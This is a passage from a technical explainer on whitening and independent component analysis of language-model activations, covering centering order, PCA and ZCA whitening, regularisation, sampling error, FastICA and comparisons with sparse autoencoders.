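The approximation also shows that this order loses each token's deviation along the mean. This is only one direction out of d, so the loss is usually small, but that direction can be important. If the constant 100 is in the second coordinate instead of a third coordinate, only the first coordinate remains. The two features then point in almost the same direction, and neither ICA nor an SAE can reliably distinguish them.

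The order therefore matters more when γ is large, because normalising first preserves the size of the deviations while centering first erases it. When the mean is close to zero, the two orders give nearly the same result and both erase it. GPT-2, with γ below 1, is closer to this second case, so an analyst who wants to preserve deviation size there should scale the whole dataset by a single constant.

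Published pipelines differ in whether they center or normalise first, often without comment. Liu and Han normalise first. Gao and colleagues in effect do the same, because their SAE subtracts its learned bias from activations that already have length one. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) center first in their SAEs for robot-control models, subtracting a learned bias and then the average coordinate before dividing by the length.

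Subtracting a learned bias before normalisation is risky if the SAE has to reconstruct the normalised activation, as in Mai and colleagues' setup. Moving the bias far away from the data makes all the normalised activations nearly identical, and a single latent can then reconstruct them almost perfectly, so training could lower the loss without learning anything about the features. Estimating the mean once and keeping it fixed prevents this.

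## Whitening: the calculation and what it removes

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation nearly separated the two example features, but it barely helped after a 45-degree rotation of the axes. Whitening does not depend on the axes in this way because it rescales activations along their principal components, whatever direction those have. Afterwards, every direction has variance one and no two coordinates are correlated.

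### The calculation step by step

To whiten n activations with d coordinates each, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Compute the mean μ and subtract it from every activation.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ, the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over the tokens.
3. Find its eigendecomposition, Σ = EDEᵀ, where the columns of E are the principal components, each of length one, and D holds the eigenvalues λᵢ.
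4. Multiply each centered activation by W = D^(−1/2)Eᵀ. The factor Eᵀ rewrites the activation in terms of the principal components, and D^(−1/2) divides its i-th coordinate by √λᵢ.
5. Save μ and the inverse map W⁻¹ = ED^(1/2), which turns a whitened vector z back into the activation W⁻¹z + μ.

The covariance of the whitened data is WΣWᵀ. Because EᵀE = I, this simplifies to D^(−1/2)DD^(−1/2), which is the identity matrix.

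In the two-feature example, the eigenvalues are 2.28 and 0.057, and the principal components lie about 1 degree from the coordinate axes. Whitening divides by √2.28 = 1.51 along the first component and by √0.057 = 0.24 along the second. The feature directions (5, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) become

Wa₁ = (3.31, −0.41) and Wa₂ = (0.41, 3.31)

Their cosine was 0.6 and is now exactly zero. Their lengths were 5 and 1 and are now both 3.33. The four possible activations, which were the corners of a long, thin parallelogram, are now the corners of a square:

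| Features on | Activation | Whitened activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (−0.37, −0.29) |
| 1 only | (5, 0) | (2.94, −0.70) |
| 2 only | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.04, 3.02) |
| Both | (5.6, 0.8) | (3.34, 2.61) |

Feature 1 contributed 96% of the variance before whitening and contributes half of it afterwards. The new length, 3.33, is 1/0.3, where 0.3 is the standard deviation of a feature that is on for 10% of tokens. A feature's whitened length depends only on how much its activation varies, not on how strongly the network wrote it. If feature 2 were on for one token in 1,000, its whitened direction would have a length of about 32.

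Rotating the network's axes by 45 degrees also rotates the principal components, so the recomputed W produces the same whitened activations, except that some coordinates may change sign.

### Any rotation of a whitening matrix also whitens

The matrix W is not the only one that whitens the data. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so that QQᵀ = I. Then

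(QW)Σ(QW)ᵀ = Q(WΣWᵀ)Qᵀ = QQᵀ = I

and QW whitens the data as well as W does. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, show that this accounts for all the freedom there is. Every whitening matrix satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ and has the form QΣ^(−1/2), where Σ^(−1/2) = ED^(−1/2)Eᵀ.

The covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, while the unknown d × d feature matrix has d². Whitening therefore determines slightly more than half of the unknowns. The remaining d(d − 1)/2 are the angles of a rotation, which ICA finds from non-Gaussianity. In the two-feature example, the one remaining unknown is the 7-degree angle between the features and the axes of the whitened data.

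Two choices of Q are common. PCA whitening uses D^(−1/2)Eᵀ, the matrix in the steps above, whose output coordinates correspond to principal components. ZCA whitening (for "zero-phase component analysis") uses ED^(−1/2)Eᵀ, which applies the same matrix and then rotates the result back towards the original axes. In the example, ZCA whitening gives the features (3.32, −0.34) and (0.34, 3.32), only 1 degree away from the PCA result because the principal components were already close to the axes.

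ZCA keeps the whitened data as close as possible to the centered data. Kessy and colleagues prove this by writing the average squared distance between the two as

d − 2 · trace(QΣ^(1/2)) + trace(Σ)

where the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. Only the middle term depends on Q, and the trace in it is largest when Q = I. PCA whitening is optimal for a different purpose. It packs as much of the original variance as possible into the first coordinate, then as much of the remainder as possible into the second, and so on.

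Kessy and colleagues compared five whitening methods on a dataset with four measurements of each of 150 iris flowers. For four of these methods, the table gives the correlation between each whitened coordinate and the original measurement in the same position. ZCA-cor first standardises each coordinate and then applies ZCA. Cholesky whitening uses a triangular matrix, so its result depends on the order of the coordinates.

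| Method | Sepal length | Sepal width | Petal length | Petal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| ZCA | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| ZCA-cor | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Cholesky | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

An analyst can still think of the third coordinate as a version of petal length after ZCA or ZCA-cor whitening, but not after PCA whitening. Kessy and colleagues recommend ZCA-cor for keeping coordinates recognisable, because the units of measurement don't affect it.

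The choice between PCA and ZCA whitening matters little for activations because the two results differ only by a rotation. ICA searches over all rotations, so it can reach the same components from either one. An SAE's encoder and decoder can rotate with the data, so the best dictionary is also the same up to that rotation. Training may still differ slightly because Adam adjusts each weight separately. Sarawatula and Klindt use PCA whitening for their language models and ZCA whitening in a simulation. They call both PCA whitening, but the mislabelling is harmless given this equivalence.

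PCA whitening suits an analyst who wants to drop low-variance directions, since this only requires deleting rows of W. ZCA whitening is preferable when the original coordinates are meaningful, as neurons may be. ZCA is also more stable across samples. Eigenvectors have no fixed sign, and when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the sample can rotate their eigenvectors by a large angle, while Σ^(−1/2) barely changes. With either method, an SAE trained on whitened activations works only with the W used in training, so the analyst should store that matrix with the SAE.

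### Why uncorrelated features become perpendicular

The right angle in the two-feature example follows from a general result. Suppose that the linear model holds without noise and that the feature strengths are uncorrelated. Let σⱼ now be the standard deviation of feature j's strength, and let S be the diagonal matrix of these values. The covariance of the activations is then

Σ = AS²Aᵀ

Define M = WAS. Its columns are the whitened feature directions, each multiplied by the standard deviation of that feature's strength. Then

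MMᵀ = WAS²AᵀWᵀ = WΣWᵀ = I

so the rows of M are perpendicular to each other and have length one.

If there are as many features as dimensions, M is square. A square matrix with orthonormal rows also has orthonormal columns, so the whitened feature directions are all perpendicular, whatever the angles between them were before whitening. In the example, each column has length 0.3 × 3.33 ≈ 1.

If there are more features than dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis claims, the columns can't all be perpendicular. The equation MMᵀ = I still holds, but it now says only that the columns form a tight frame. A set of vectors f₁, …, fₘ is a tight frame if there is a constant c such that

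(f₁ · u)² + … + (fₘ · u)² = c‖u‖² for every vector u

Together, the vectors in the set cover every direction equally. When c = 1, as it is for the columns of M, the set is a Parseval frame.

*The Paulsen Problem in Operator Theory* (2011) describes a standard way to turn any frame into a Parseval frame, which is to multiply every vector by the inverse square root of the sum of all fⱼfⱼᵀ. If the vectors are the original feature directions times their standard deviations, this sum is Σ, and the operation is ZCA whitening. The paper also notes that the result is the closest Parseval frame to the original vectors, so ZCA moves the scaled features by the smallest total squared distance that whitening allows. *Optimal properties of the canonical tight probabilistic frame* (2017) adds that any rotation of a Parseval frame is also a Parseval frame, which is the same rotational freedom that whitening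 has.

Being a tight frame is a much weaker property than being perpendicular. Two copies of the same perpendicular axes together form a tight frame. Some versions of ICA with more components than dimensions penalise the squared cosines between components to keep them apart. Livezey, Bujan and Sommer (2016), in *Learning overcomplete, low coherence dictionaries with linear inference*, show that a dictionary made of duplicated axes has the lowest possible penalty. When they minimised this penalty starting from two slightly noisy copies of the same 32 axes, the near-duplicates stayed nearly parallel.

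Whitening can even push features together. Add a third independent feature to the two-feature example, with direction a₃ = (0, 1), strength 1 and probability 0.1. The angles between the directions change as follows:

| Pair | Angle before whitening | Angle after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Features 1 and 2 | 53° | 83° |
| Features 1 and 3 | 90° | 94° |
| Features 2 and 3 | 37° | 11° |

Features 2 and 3 differ mainly in the first coordinate, where feature 1 has a very large variance. Whitening shrinks that coordinate, which removes most of the difference between features 2 and 3. They would then be harder to separate with a sparse method, although whitening made features 1 and 2 easier to separate.

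With many features, the guarantee applies only to the average overlap between them. If all m columns of M have the same length, the average squared cosine between different columns is (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). For 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, this gives a root-mean-square cosine of 0.0151, compared with 0.0156 for random directions. Whitening therefore keeps uncorrelated features from crowding into a few directions, but it separates them only slightly better than random placement would.

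Whitening removes the original angles between features from the data. If two networks had the same feature strengths but different feature angles, and each had as many features as dimensions, their whitened data would be the same up to a rotation, and the difference would remain only in the stored whitening matrix W.

This is a loss only if the original angles mean something. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, argues that they depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. If the next layer applies a weight matrix to the activation, multiplying the activation by any invertible matrix D and the weights by D⁻¹ leaves the network's output unchanged. Cain treats whitening as one way of fixing the coordinates. The argument doesn't fully carry over to the residual stream, because RMSNorm divides by the activation's length, which most choices of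 D would change.

### What happens to correlated features

Suppose the two features in the example represent Python code and indented lines, and their strengths have a correlation of 0.5. Each is still on for 10% of tokens, but both are on for 5.5% instead of 1%.

If R is the correlation matrix of the feature strengths, the covariance of the activations is ASRSAᵀ, and whitening gives MRMᵀ = I. With as many features as dimensions, this means that

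MᵀM = R⁻¹

For two features with correlation ρ, the cosine between the whitened directions is −ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 puts them 120 degrees apart. Positively correlated features stretch the data along the sum of their directions. Whitening undoes that stretch, which leaves the two directions more than 90 degrees apart.

Perpendicular axes cannot match directions that are 120 degrees apart. Placing one axis on the first feature leaves the other at least 30 degrees from the second. Splitting the error equally leaves each axis 15 degrees from its feature, and no perpendicular pair can be closer to both. Turning on the second feature then lowers the first axis's score by 27% of the amount that the first feature adds, so a token with both features would seem to have less of each than a token with only one.

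Negative correlations have the opposite effect. If a corpus is 45% English and 45% French and no token belongs to both, the two language features have a correlation of −0.82, and their whitened directions are only 35 degrees apart.

With more than two features, the cosine of the angle between two whitened directions is minus the features' partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after accounting for all the other features. If two features occur together only because both depend linearly on a third, their whitened directions are still perpendicular. These results require as many features as dimensions.

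Features that overlap in direction can produce the same covariance matrix as features that occur together. For example, two perpendicular directions whose strengths have a correlation of 0.5 can produce the same matrix as two uncorrelated features 60 degrees apart. Whitening applies the same transformation in both cases, which makes the uncorrelated features perpendicular but moves the correlated ones, which were already perpendicular, to 120 degrees apart.

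### Noise in low-variance directions

Whitening multiplies the data along a direction with variance λ by 1/√λ, so it magnifies the directions with the least variance the most. If these directions contain mostly noise, that noise ends up with the same variance as the data in every other direction.

Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions. The noise has a variance of 0.001 in every direction, and features add a variance of 1 in only 100 of them. Noise makes up about 1% of the total variance. After whitening, the 900 directions that contain only noise hold 90% of the variance. Whitening doesn't change the ratio of signal to noise along any single direction, but a method that minimises squared error in the whitened space would give most of the weight to noise. Sarawatula and Klindt suspect that this partly explains why their whitened SAEs reconstruct activations somewhat less well.

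The usual remedy is to add a small constant ε to every eigenvalue before taking the square root. A direction with variance λ then ends up with a variance of

λ/(λ + ε)

instead of one. Directions with λ far above ε are almost fully whitened, those far below ε nearly vanish, and a direction with λ = ε ends up with a variance of 0.5. In the 1,000-dimensional example, ε = 0.01 reduces the share of noise after whitening from 90% to 45%, and ε = 0.1 reduces it to 9%.

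Adding ε makes the whitening incomplete. With ε = 0.057 in the two-feature example, the features end up 85 degrees apart instead of 90. The inverse map must also include ε. Dividing by √(λ + ε) to whiten but multiplying by √λ to invert would shrink a direction with λ = ε to 71% of its proper size.

No single ε is correct for every case, because a low-variance direction isn't necessarily noise. For example, GPT-2 made poor predictions without the many low-variance directions in its final layer. The choice of ε therefore depends on how much you assume such directions matter, from a tiny ε if they are all worth describing to a large one if they are unimportant.

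A common choice for ε is a fraction of the largest eigenvalue, but this works poorly when outlier tokens inflate that eigenvalue. For this reason, Delisle and Tan's choice of one ten-thousandth barely whitened Qwen-2.5-7B. From their figures for PC1's share of the variance, one can calculate how much variance the same fraction leaves in a typical direction of each model, where "typical" means having the average variance of all directions except PC1.

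| Model | All tokens | Without first and special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.009 |

Full whitening would give 1.00 everywhere. The same rule for ε therefore whitens Llama-3.1-8B almost completely or hardly at all, depending on whether the analyst keeps the first token of each text. In Pythia and Qwen, dropping these tokens doesn't help much. Most directions have less than the average variance, so ε shrinks them even more than the table shows.

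A safer approach is to remove activation vectors with outlying lengths, recompute the covariance, and set ε relative to the median eigenvalue. If ε is one hundredth of the median eigenvalue, the corresponding direction has a variance of about 0.99 after whitening, instead of 1.

Outliers also cause numerical trouble. With all tokens included, PC1's variance in Qwen-2.5-7B is nearly three million times the average variance of the other directions. Single-precision numbers have about seven significant digits, so rounding errors in the covariance matrix can approach the size of the smaller variances. Computing the covariance and its eigendecomposition in double precision avoids this problem and adds little overhead.

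An earlier preprocessing step can make some eigenvalues exactly zero. For example, subtracting the mean of each activation vector's own coordinates leaves no variance along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Whitening would then divide by zero or, worse, by a tiny rounding error. The analyst should remove that direction before whitening instead of relying on ε.

### Whitening with too few tokens

So far we have assumed that the covariance matrix is known exactly, but an analyst has to estimate it from a sample. With many dimensions, the estimated eigenvalues can be far from the true ones even when the sample seems large.

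The Marchenko–Pastur law, a result from random matrix theory, describes the error. Take n independent samples of data that are already white, so that every true eigenvalue is one. When d and n are both large, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance spread over the range

(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))²

*Spectrum estimation for large dimensional covariance matrices using random matrix theory* points out that someone who plots the sample eigenvalues would think some directions are more informative than others, even when all of them are equally informative. *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions* (2016) also warns that the largest sample eigenvalue tends to be too high unless d/n is close to zero.

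Whitening divides by these estimates, so it shrinks a direction too much if the sample overestimates its variance and magnifies it too much if the sample underestimates it. The sample still comes out perfectly white, so the error appears only on new tokens. The table gives the ideal ranges for the sample sizes in three papers, without any ε.

| Whitening fitted by | Tokens | d | Sample eigenvalues of white data | Variance on new tokens |
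|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarawatula and Klindt, Pythia-160M | 20,480 | 768 | 0.65 to 1.42 | 0.70 to 1.54 |
| Sarawatula and Klindt, Gemma-2-2B | 32,768 | 2,304 | 0.54 to 1.60 | 0.62 to 1.85 |
| Delisle and Tan, Qwen-2.5-7B | 200,000 | 3,584 | 0.75 to 1.29 | 0.78 to 1.33 |
| Liu and Han, Gemma-2-2B | 1,000,000 | 2,304 | 0.91 to 1.10 | 0.91 to 1.10 |

The last column holds whatever the true covariance is, not only for white data, because whitening rescales the sampling errors along with everything else. *Separation Is a Riesz Energy* (2026) derives the corresponding result for feature directions. With as many uncorrelated features as dimensions, exact whitening gives MᵀM = I, but whitening with an estimated covariance gives

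MᵀM = (I + N)⁻¹

where N is the sampling error in the covariance of the standardised feature strengths. The features are therefore only approximately perpendicular.

The deviation is tiny for any one pair of features. The sample correlation between two independent features is typically about 1/√n, or 0.007 for 20,480 tokens, which changes the angle between them by less than half a degree. The large errors in the table come from directions that combine small errors from hundreds of features. A method that searches for unusual directions could favor those combinations.

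Variance estimates are less accurate for rare features because the sample contains few examples of them. A feature that is active on one token in 1,000 appears only about 20 times in a sample of 20,480 tokens. The typical error in its estimated variance is 22%, compared with 1% for a feature with Gaussian strengths.

The real errors are larger than these ideal ones, partly because tokens from the same text resemble each other. Liu and Han draw their million tokens from 10,000 documents, an average of about 100 tokens per document. If 20,480 tokens contained only as much information as 2,048 independent ones, the range for Pythia-160M would widen from 0.65–1.42 to 0.15–2.60.

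Second, long activations count for more in the covariance. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) gives a version of the Marchenko–Pastur law for samples with unequal variances. If half of the activations are three times as long as the others, the sample eigenvalues have the same variance as they would with 61% as many activations of equal length. Massive activations can make the effective sample size far smaller. Removing outliers or normalising the length of each activation therefore also makes whitening more accurate.

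If there are fewer tokens than dimensions, some sample eigenvalues are exactly zero and the calculation fails. Kessy and colleagues advise using a regularised covariance estimate in that case. One such estimate, called shrinkage, averages the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix, which pulls high eigenvalues down and low ones up.

For language models, collecting more tokens is usually the better solution, because it only requires running the model on more text. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) illustrates the problem using image collections with about as many images as pixels per image, where obtaining more images may be impossible. About 400 independent tokens per dimension, or about 1.6 million tokens for d = 4,096, keep the ideal range within 10% of one.

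### Checking whiteness on held-out text

The analyst should test the whitening by applying the stored μ and W to tokens from documents that were not used to fit them. Testing on the tokens used to fit W is uninformative because, without ε, their whitened covariance is the identity matrix by construction. Splitting the data by token rather than by document would put neighbouring tokens from one document in both sets and make the whitening look better than it is. As a similar precaution, the proof in *Separation Is a Riesz Energy* estimates the covariance on one part of the data and uses it to whiten other parts.

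The simplest measurement is the variance of each PCA-whitened coordinate on the held-out tokens. With n independent fitting tokens, these variances should average about 1/(1 − d/n), which is 1.04 for Sarawatula and Klindt's Pythia-160M sample and 1.08 for their Gemma sample. A clearly higher average suggests that the fitting tokens were too few, too similar to each other, or from a different kind of text than the held-out tokens. If the analyst used ε, the target variance for each coordinate is λ/(λ + ε) instead of one.

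Correlations between coordinates need a separate check. On n′ held-out tokens, their size should typically be √(1/n + 1/n′), or about 0.01 when both samples contain 20,480 independent tokens. The eigenvalues of the held-out covariance matrix are harder to interpret because sampling error spreads them out even when the data are perfectly whitened. With 20,480 tokens in 768 dimensions, they would fall between 0.65 and 1.42. Running Gaussian data with the same d, n and n′ through the same steps gives a fair comparison.

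The pattern of the deviations helps identify the cause. If the held-out variance is too high mainly in the coordinates with the smallest eigenvalues, the sample probably underestimated those eigenvalues, and more tokens or a larger ε should help. A few coordinates with enormous held-out variance suggest outlier tokens that the fitting sample missed. If the data are white on Wikipedia articles but not on code, the fitting sample needs to include code, because more Wikipedia tokens won't fix the problem.

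## Whitening, dimension reduction and the basis that ICA returns

Whitening leaves the rotation of the activations undetermined, and ICA finds the rotation that makes the scores least Gaussian. Which features it isolates depends on how often they are active, how many features share the space, and how many directions and tokens the analyst kept.

### How FastICA finds the rotation

FastICA represents a rotation as a set of perpendicular unit vectors in the whitened space. Each component has one vector w, and its score on a whitened activation z is w · z.

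FastICA measures how far the scores are from Gaussian by averaging a contrast function over all tokens. With log cosh, the average is about 0.375 for Gaussian scores and lower for scores that stay near zero on most tokens and are large on a few. In the two-feature example, the average is 0.28 for a score that isolates one feature, 0.30 for an equal difference of the two features, and 0.34 for an equal sum. Liu and Han write the objective as maximizing this average. For heavy-tailed components the solution is a minimum, but the algorithm's update is the same in both cases apart from a sign.

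The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with random perpendicular vectors, one for each component.
2. Replace each vector w by w⁺ = mean of [z tanh(w · z)] − w · mean of [1 − tanh²(w · z)].
3. Collect the new vectors as the rows of a matrix B and replace B by (BBᵀ)^(−1/2)B, which makes the rows perpendicular again and gives them length one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vectors stop turning.

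The function tanh is the derivative of log cosh. At a solution, the mean of z tanh(w · z) points along w, because if it had a part perpendicular to w, rotating w could still improve the contrast. The other term in the update makes convergence fast. Newton's method, the standard way to speed up such a search, would require inverting a d × d matrix of second derivatives for every component. On whitened data the average of zzᵀ is the identity, so FastICA can approximate that matrix by a multiple of the identity and skip the inversion. FastICA also needs no learning rate.

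In the two-feature example, a vector that starts 30 degrees from the whitened direction of feature 1 is 1.3 degrees away after one update and less than 0.1 degrees away after two. The vector's sign also flips, which makes no difference to ICA.

Step 3 uses the same inverse square root as ZCA whitening and returns the set of perpendicular vectors closest to the updated ones. Without it, many vectors would converge on the same few highly non-Gaussian directions. Some versions of FastICA find one component at a time and keep each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones, so errors in the early components carry over to the later ones. Liu and Han update all the components together, which avoids this problem and suits a GPU.

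The usual stopping rule treats a component as converged when the absolute cosine between its current and previous vectors is within 10⁻⁴ of one. This tolerance still allows the vector to turn by up to 0.8 degrees per step.

The resulting components are perpendicular only in the whitened space. Undoing the whitening restores the original angles between the features, such as the 53 degrees in the two-feature example.

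### Which features stand out

An on-off feature that is on with probability p has variance p(1 − p). Its fourth central moment is p(1 − p)(1 − 3p(1 − p)), so its excess kurtosis is

(1 − 6p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p))

| Feature is on for | Variance | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of tokens | 0.001 | 995 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 95 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 5.1 |
| 21.1% | 0.167 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −2 |

Rare features are the easiest for ICA to separate, as long as there are no more features than dimensions. A feature that is on for about 21% of tokens has the same kurtosis as a Gaussian, even though its distribution is not Gaussian. Log cosh has a similar problem near 23%. A feature for nouns could fall in this range. If only one feature does, ICA can still find it, because the other components leave just one perpendicular direction. Two or more would be hard to separate from each other.

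Features that are on for 21% to 79% of tokens have negative excess kurtosis. FastICA can find these too, because it searches for scores that differ from a Gaussian in either direction.

Real features also vary in strength when they are on, which raises their kurtosis. If the strengths follow an exponential distribution, a rare feature has an excess kurtosis of about 6/p instead of 1/p. A component's kurtosis is therefore only a rough guide to how often its feature occurs.

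### What the perpendicular constraint costs

Correlated features are not perpendicular after whitening, so perpendicular axes can't match them all. The Python and indentation features had a correlation of 0.5, and the best-fitting perpendicular axes were each 15 degrees off. For two features with correlation ρ, the error is half of arcsin ρ. This is about 3 degrees when ρ is 0.1, so weak correlations between pairs do little harm.

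The constraint also makes the scores uncorrelated, even if the features are correlated. Zero correlation between two components is therefore no evidence that their features occur independently. The components may still depend on each other, for example by having large scores on the same tokens.

Superposition is a more serious problem. As before, let Mⱼ be the whitened direction of feature j, multiplied by the standard deviation of the feature's strength. A component with unit vector w gives feature j the weight w · Mⱼ. If the features are uncorrelated, the squares of these weights add to one, so each square is that feature's share of the component's variance. Feature j's share is largest when w points along Mⱼ, where it equals ‖Mⱼ‖². With m features in d dimensions, these maximum shares average d/m.

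With 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, a feature would account, on average, for 1/16 of the variance of even its best component, and other features would account for the remaining 15/16.

This also changes which features stand out. The excess kurtosis of a sum of independent features is the sum of their excess kurtoses, each multiplied by the square of that feature's share of the variance. The table shows how much a feature can contribute to the kurtosis of its best component, assuming that all 65,536 features have the same strength when on, that nearly all of them are on for 1% of tokens, and that their variance is spread evenly over the space.

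| Feature is on for | With its own dimension | In superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of tokens | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 95 | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 995 | 0.04 |

In superposition, ICA favours features that are strong or common compared with their neighbours. It will miss most rare features because they have little variance and other features that overlap with their directions mask them.

### False components from too few tokens

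Non-Gaussian directions can also arise by chance. Särelä and Vigário warned in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* (2003) that, with too few samples or a lot of noise, ICA can return spike-like components that are close to zero almost everywhere and very large at one point. They describe a more severe form of the problem in signals dominated by slow fluctuations and argue that strict ICA can't solve it.

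The spikes arise because whitened activations have a mean squared length of d. If w points along one token's activation, the score on that token is typically about √d, while scores on other tokens are around one. With n tokens, that large score alone gives the component an excess kurtosis of about d²/n.

| Dimensions | Tokens | Excess kurtosis of a one-token spike |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1,000 | 590 |
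| 768 | 10,000 | 59 |
| 768 | 1,000,000 | 0.6 |
| 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 17 |

A value of 17 is easy to mistake for a real feature. Getting it below 1 takes more than d² tokens, or about 17 million for d = 4,096.

Log cosh is much less vulnerable to spikes because it grows only linearly for large scores. With a million tokens, a spike's average log cosh is practically the same as a Gaussian's. But with 1,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, the spike's average is about 0.13, compared with 0.28 for a real feature that is on for 10% of tokens, so the search selects the spike.

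An analyst can recognise a spike by sorting the tokens by score and checking whether one is far above the rest. A real feature should have a range of high-scoring tokens with something in common. A spike should also disappear when the analyst refits ICA on different text.

### Dropping low-variance directions before ICA

Many ICA implementations let the analyst keep only the principal components with the most variance. This reduces computing time and can remove noise that whitening would otherwise amplify. But variance is a poor guide to which features ICA could find. A feature that is on for half of the tokens has 250 times the variance of an equally strong feature that is on for 0.1%, yet ICA would find the rare one far more easily if each had its own dimension.

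Dropping a direction doesn't cleanly remove a feature either. In the two-feature example, the first principal component holds 97.6% of the variance, but keeping only that component leaves a single score proportional to s₁ + 0.12s₂. Feature 2 no longer has its own component and is mixed into the score for feature 1.

The best evidence on this comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode picks up a mixture of sources, which researchers separate with ICA. *Applying dimension reduction to EEG data by Principal Component Analysis* (Artoni, Delorme and Makeig, 2018) compared ICA with and without prior dimension reduction on recordings from 14 people, with about 70 channels each.

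EEG has a physical benchmark for ICA components that language models lack. A small patch of active cortex produces a scalp pattern like that of a single electric dipole, so a component with such a "dipolar" pattern is physically plausible. Artoni and colleagues also refitted ICA on resampled data to see how stable the components were.

| Measure | All dimensions | Components holding 95% of variance |
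|---|---|---|
| Mean number of dipolar components per person | 30 | 10 |
| Median stability of components | 90% | 76% |
| People with a component for a well-known frontal brain rhythm | 11 | 5 |

Even removing 1% of the variance made the results worse. Part of the drop from 30 to 10 occurs because as few as 10 to 15 principal components can hold 95% of the variance in EEG, and ICA can't return 30 components from 15 dimensions. That limit doesn't explain the loss of stability. Artoni and colleagues point out that PCA puts as much variance as possible into each component, regardless of how many sources it comes from, whereas ICA tries to separate the variance by source. Reduction might help if a few strong sources had nearly perpendicular patterns and everything else were noise, but EEG sources typically have a continuous range of strengths and overlapping patterns.

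Features in language models probably resemble EEG sources in this respect, so the result is a good reason for caution, though it doesn't show how large the damage would be. A fixed variance threshold is even riskier for language models if outlier tokens are still in the data. In GPT-2, the first principal component alone holds 96.7% of the variance, so keeping 95% would leave ICA with a single dimension and nothing to rotate.

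Dimension reduction is still appropriate when some directions contain no data at all, and it can help when an analyst can't collect enough tokens.

### The same whitened data with different axes

Principal components and independent components can come from the same whitened data, so comparing them shows what ICA's rotation alone contributes. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) makes this comparison for word embeddings. Unlike its activations, a word's embedding is the same vector in every context.

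"Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA" whitened 300-dimensional word embeddings with PCA and then used FastICA to find a rotation. The covariance matrix was the identity before and after the rotation, but the ICA axes were far less Gaussian and easier to understand than the whitened PCA axes. One ICA axis has its highest scores on words such as "cars" and "ferrari", and another on words related to Italy. "Ferrari" scores highly on both, which roughly describes its meaning.

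Yamagiwa and colleagues tested interpretability by adding an unrelated word to the five top words on an axis. The more consistent the top words are, the further the unrelated word should be from them. ICA scored 1.57, compared with 1.13 for PCA and 1.04 for ZCA, although all three whiten the data. Varimax, an older rotation method, scored 1.26.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested whether the axes depend on the coordinates of the embeddings. They fitted ICA separately to English and five other languages, matched the axes between languages, and used them to find translations. They then repeated this after applying a different random rotation and scaling to each language's embeddings. For comparison, they used the Procrustes method, which learns the best rotation between two languages' embeddings from known translation pairs.

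| Method | Correct translations, original embeddings | After random rotation and scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 85.0% | 18.7% |
| ICA | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| PCA | 0.9% | 0.6% |

ICA translated much less accurately than Procrustes on the original embeddings, but the random transformation barely affected its accuracy. The theory predicts this, since invertible linear maps don't affect full ICA. The matching axes are also evidence that ICA finds structure in the data, because arbitrary axes would not agree across separate fits to different languages.

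Word embeddings are an easier case than residual streams, which have outlier tokens and features that depend on context.

### Early ICA baselines on language models

When Cunningham and colleagues introduced their SAEs in 2023, they compared them with ICA and other methods. To score a direction's interpretability, they had a language model predict its activations from a written description, then measured the correlation between the predicted and real activations. On 150 directions per method, SAE latents scored far higher than ICA components in the early layers of a small Pythia model. This advantage shrank with depth, and by layer 4 the two methods were comparable. In the last layer, the SAE scored hardly better than any baseline.

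Cunningham and colleagues fitted ICA on about 4 million residual-stream activations, less data than they gave the SAEs, because ICA converged slowly. The smaller sample was probably not the main handicap, since it still provided thousands of tokens per dimension, and Liu and Han later got good results from one million activations in larger models. Liu and Han blame the implementation, a standard CPU version of FastICA that handles language model activations poorly. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether ICA is just a simple baseline or can be improved a lot.

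### Fitting ICA reliably

*ICA Lens* is the most thorough attempt so far to make ICA work on language models. Liu and Han studied GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they recorded the residual stream at one million random token positions, with up to 1,024 tokens of each document as context. They then did the following:

1. Divide each activation by its length, then center and whiten.
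2. Run FastICA with as many components as dimensions.
3. Accept the result if every component has settled. If not, accept it when 95% of the components have settled, and mark the others as unstable.
4. If fewer have settled, halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16.

Step 3 uses the softer rule because the standard rule can reject an entire layer when a few components keep oscillating. Liu and Han tested the rule and the normalisation on GPT-2's 12 layers, without step 4. The table shows how many layers passed under each combination.

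| Tokens | Strict rule, raw | Strict rule, normalised | Softer rule, raw | Softer rule, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

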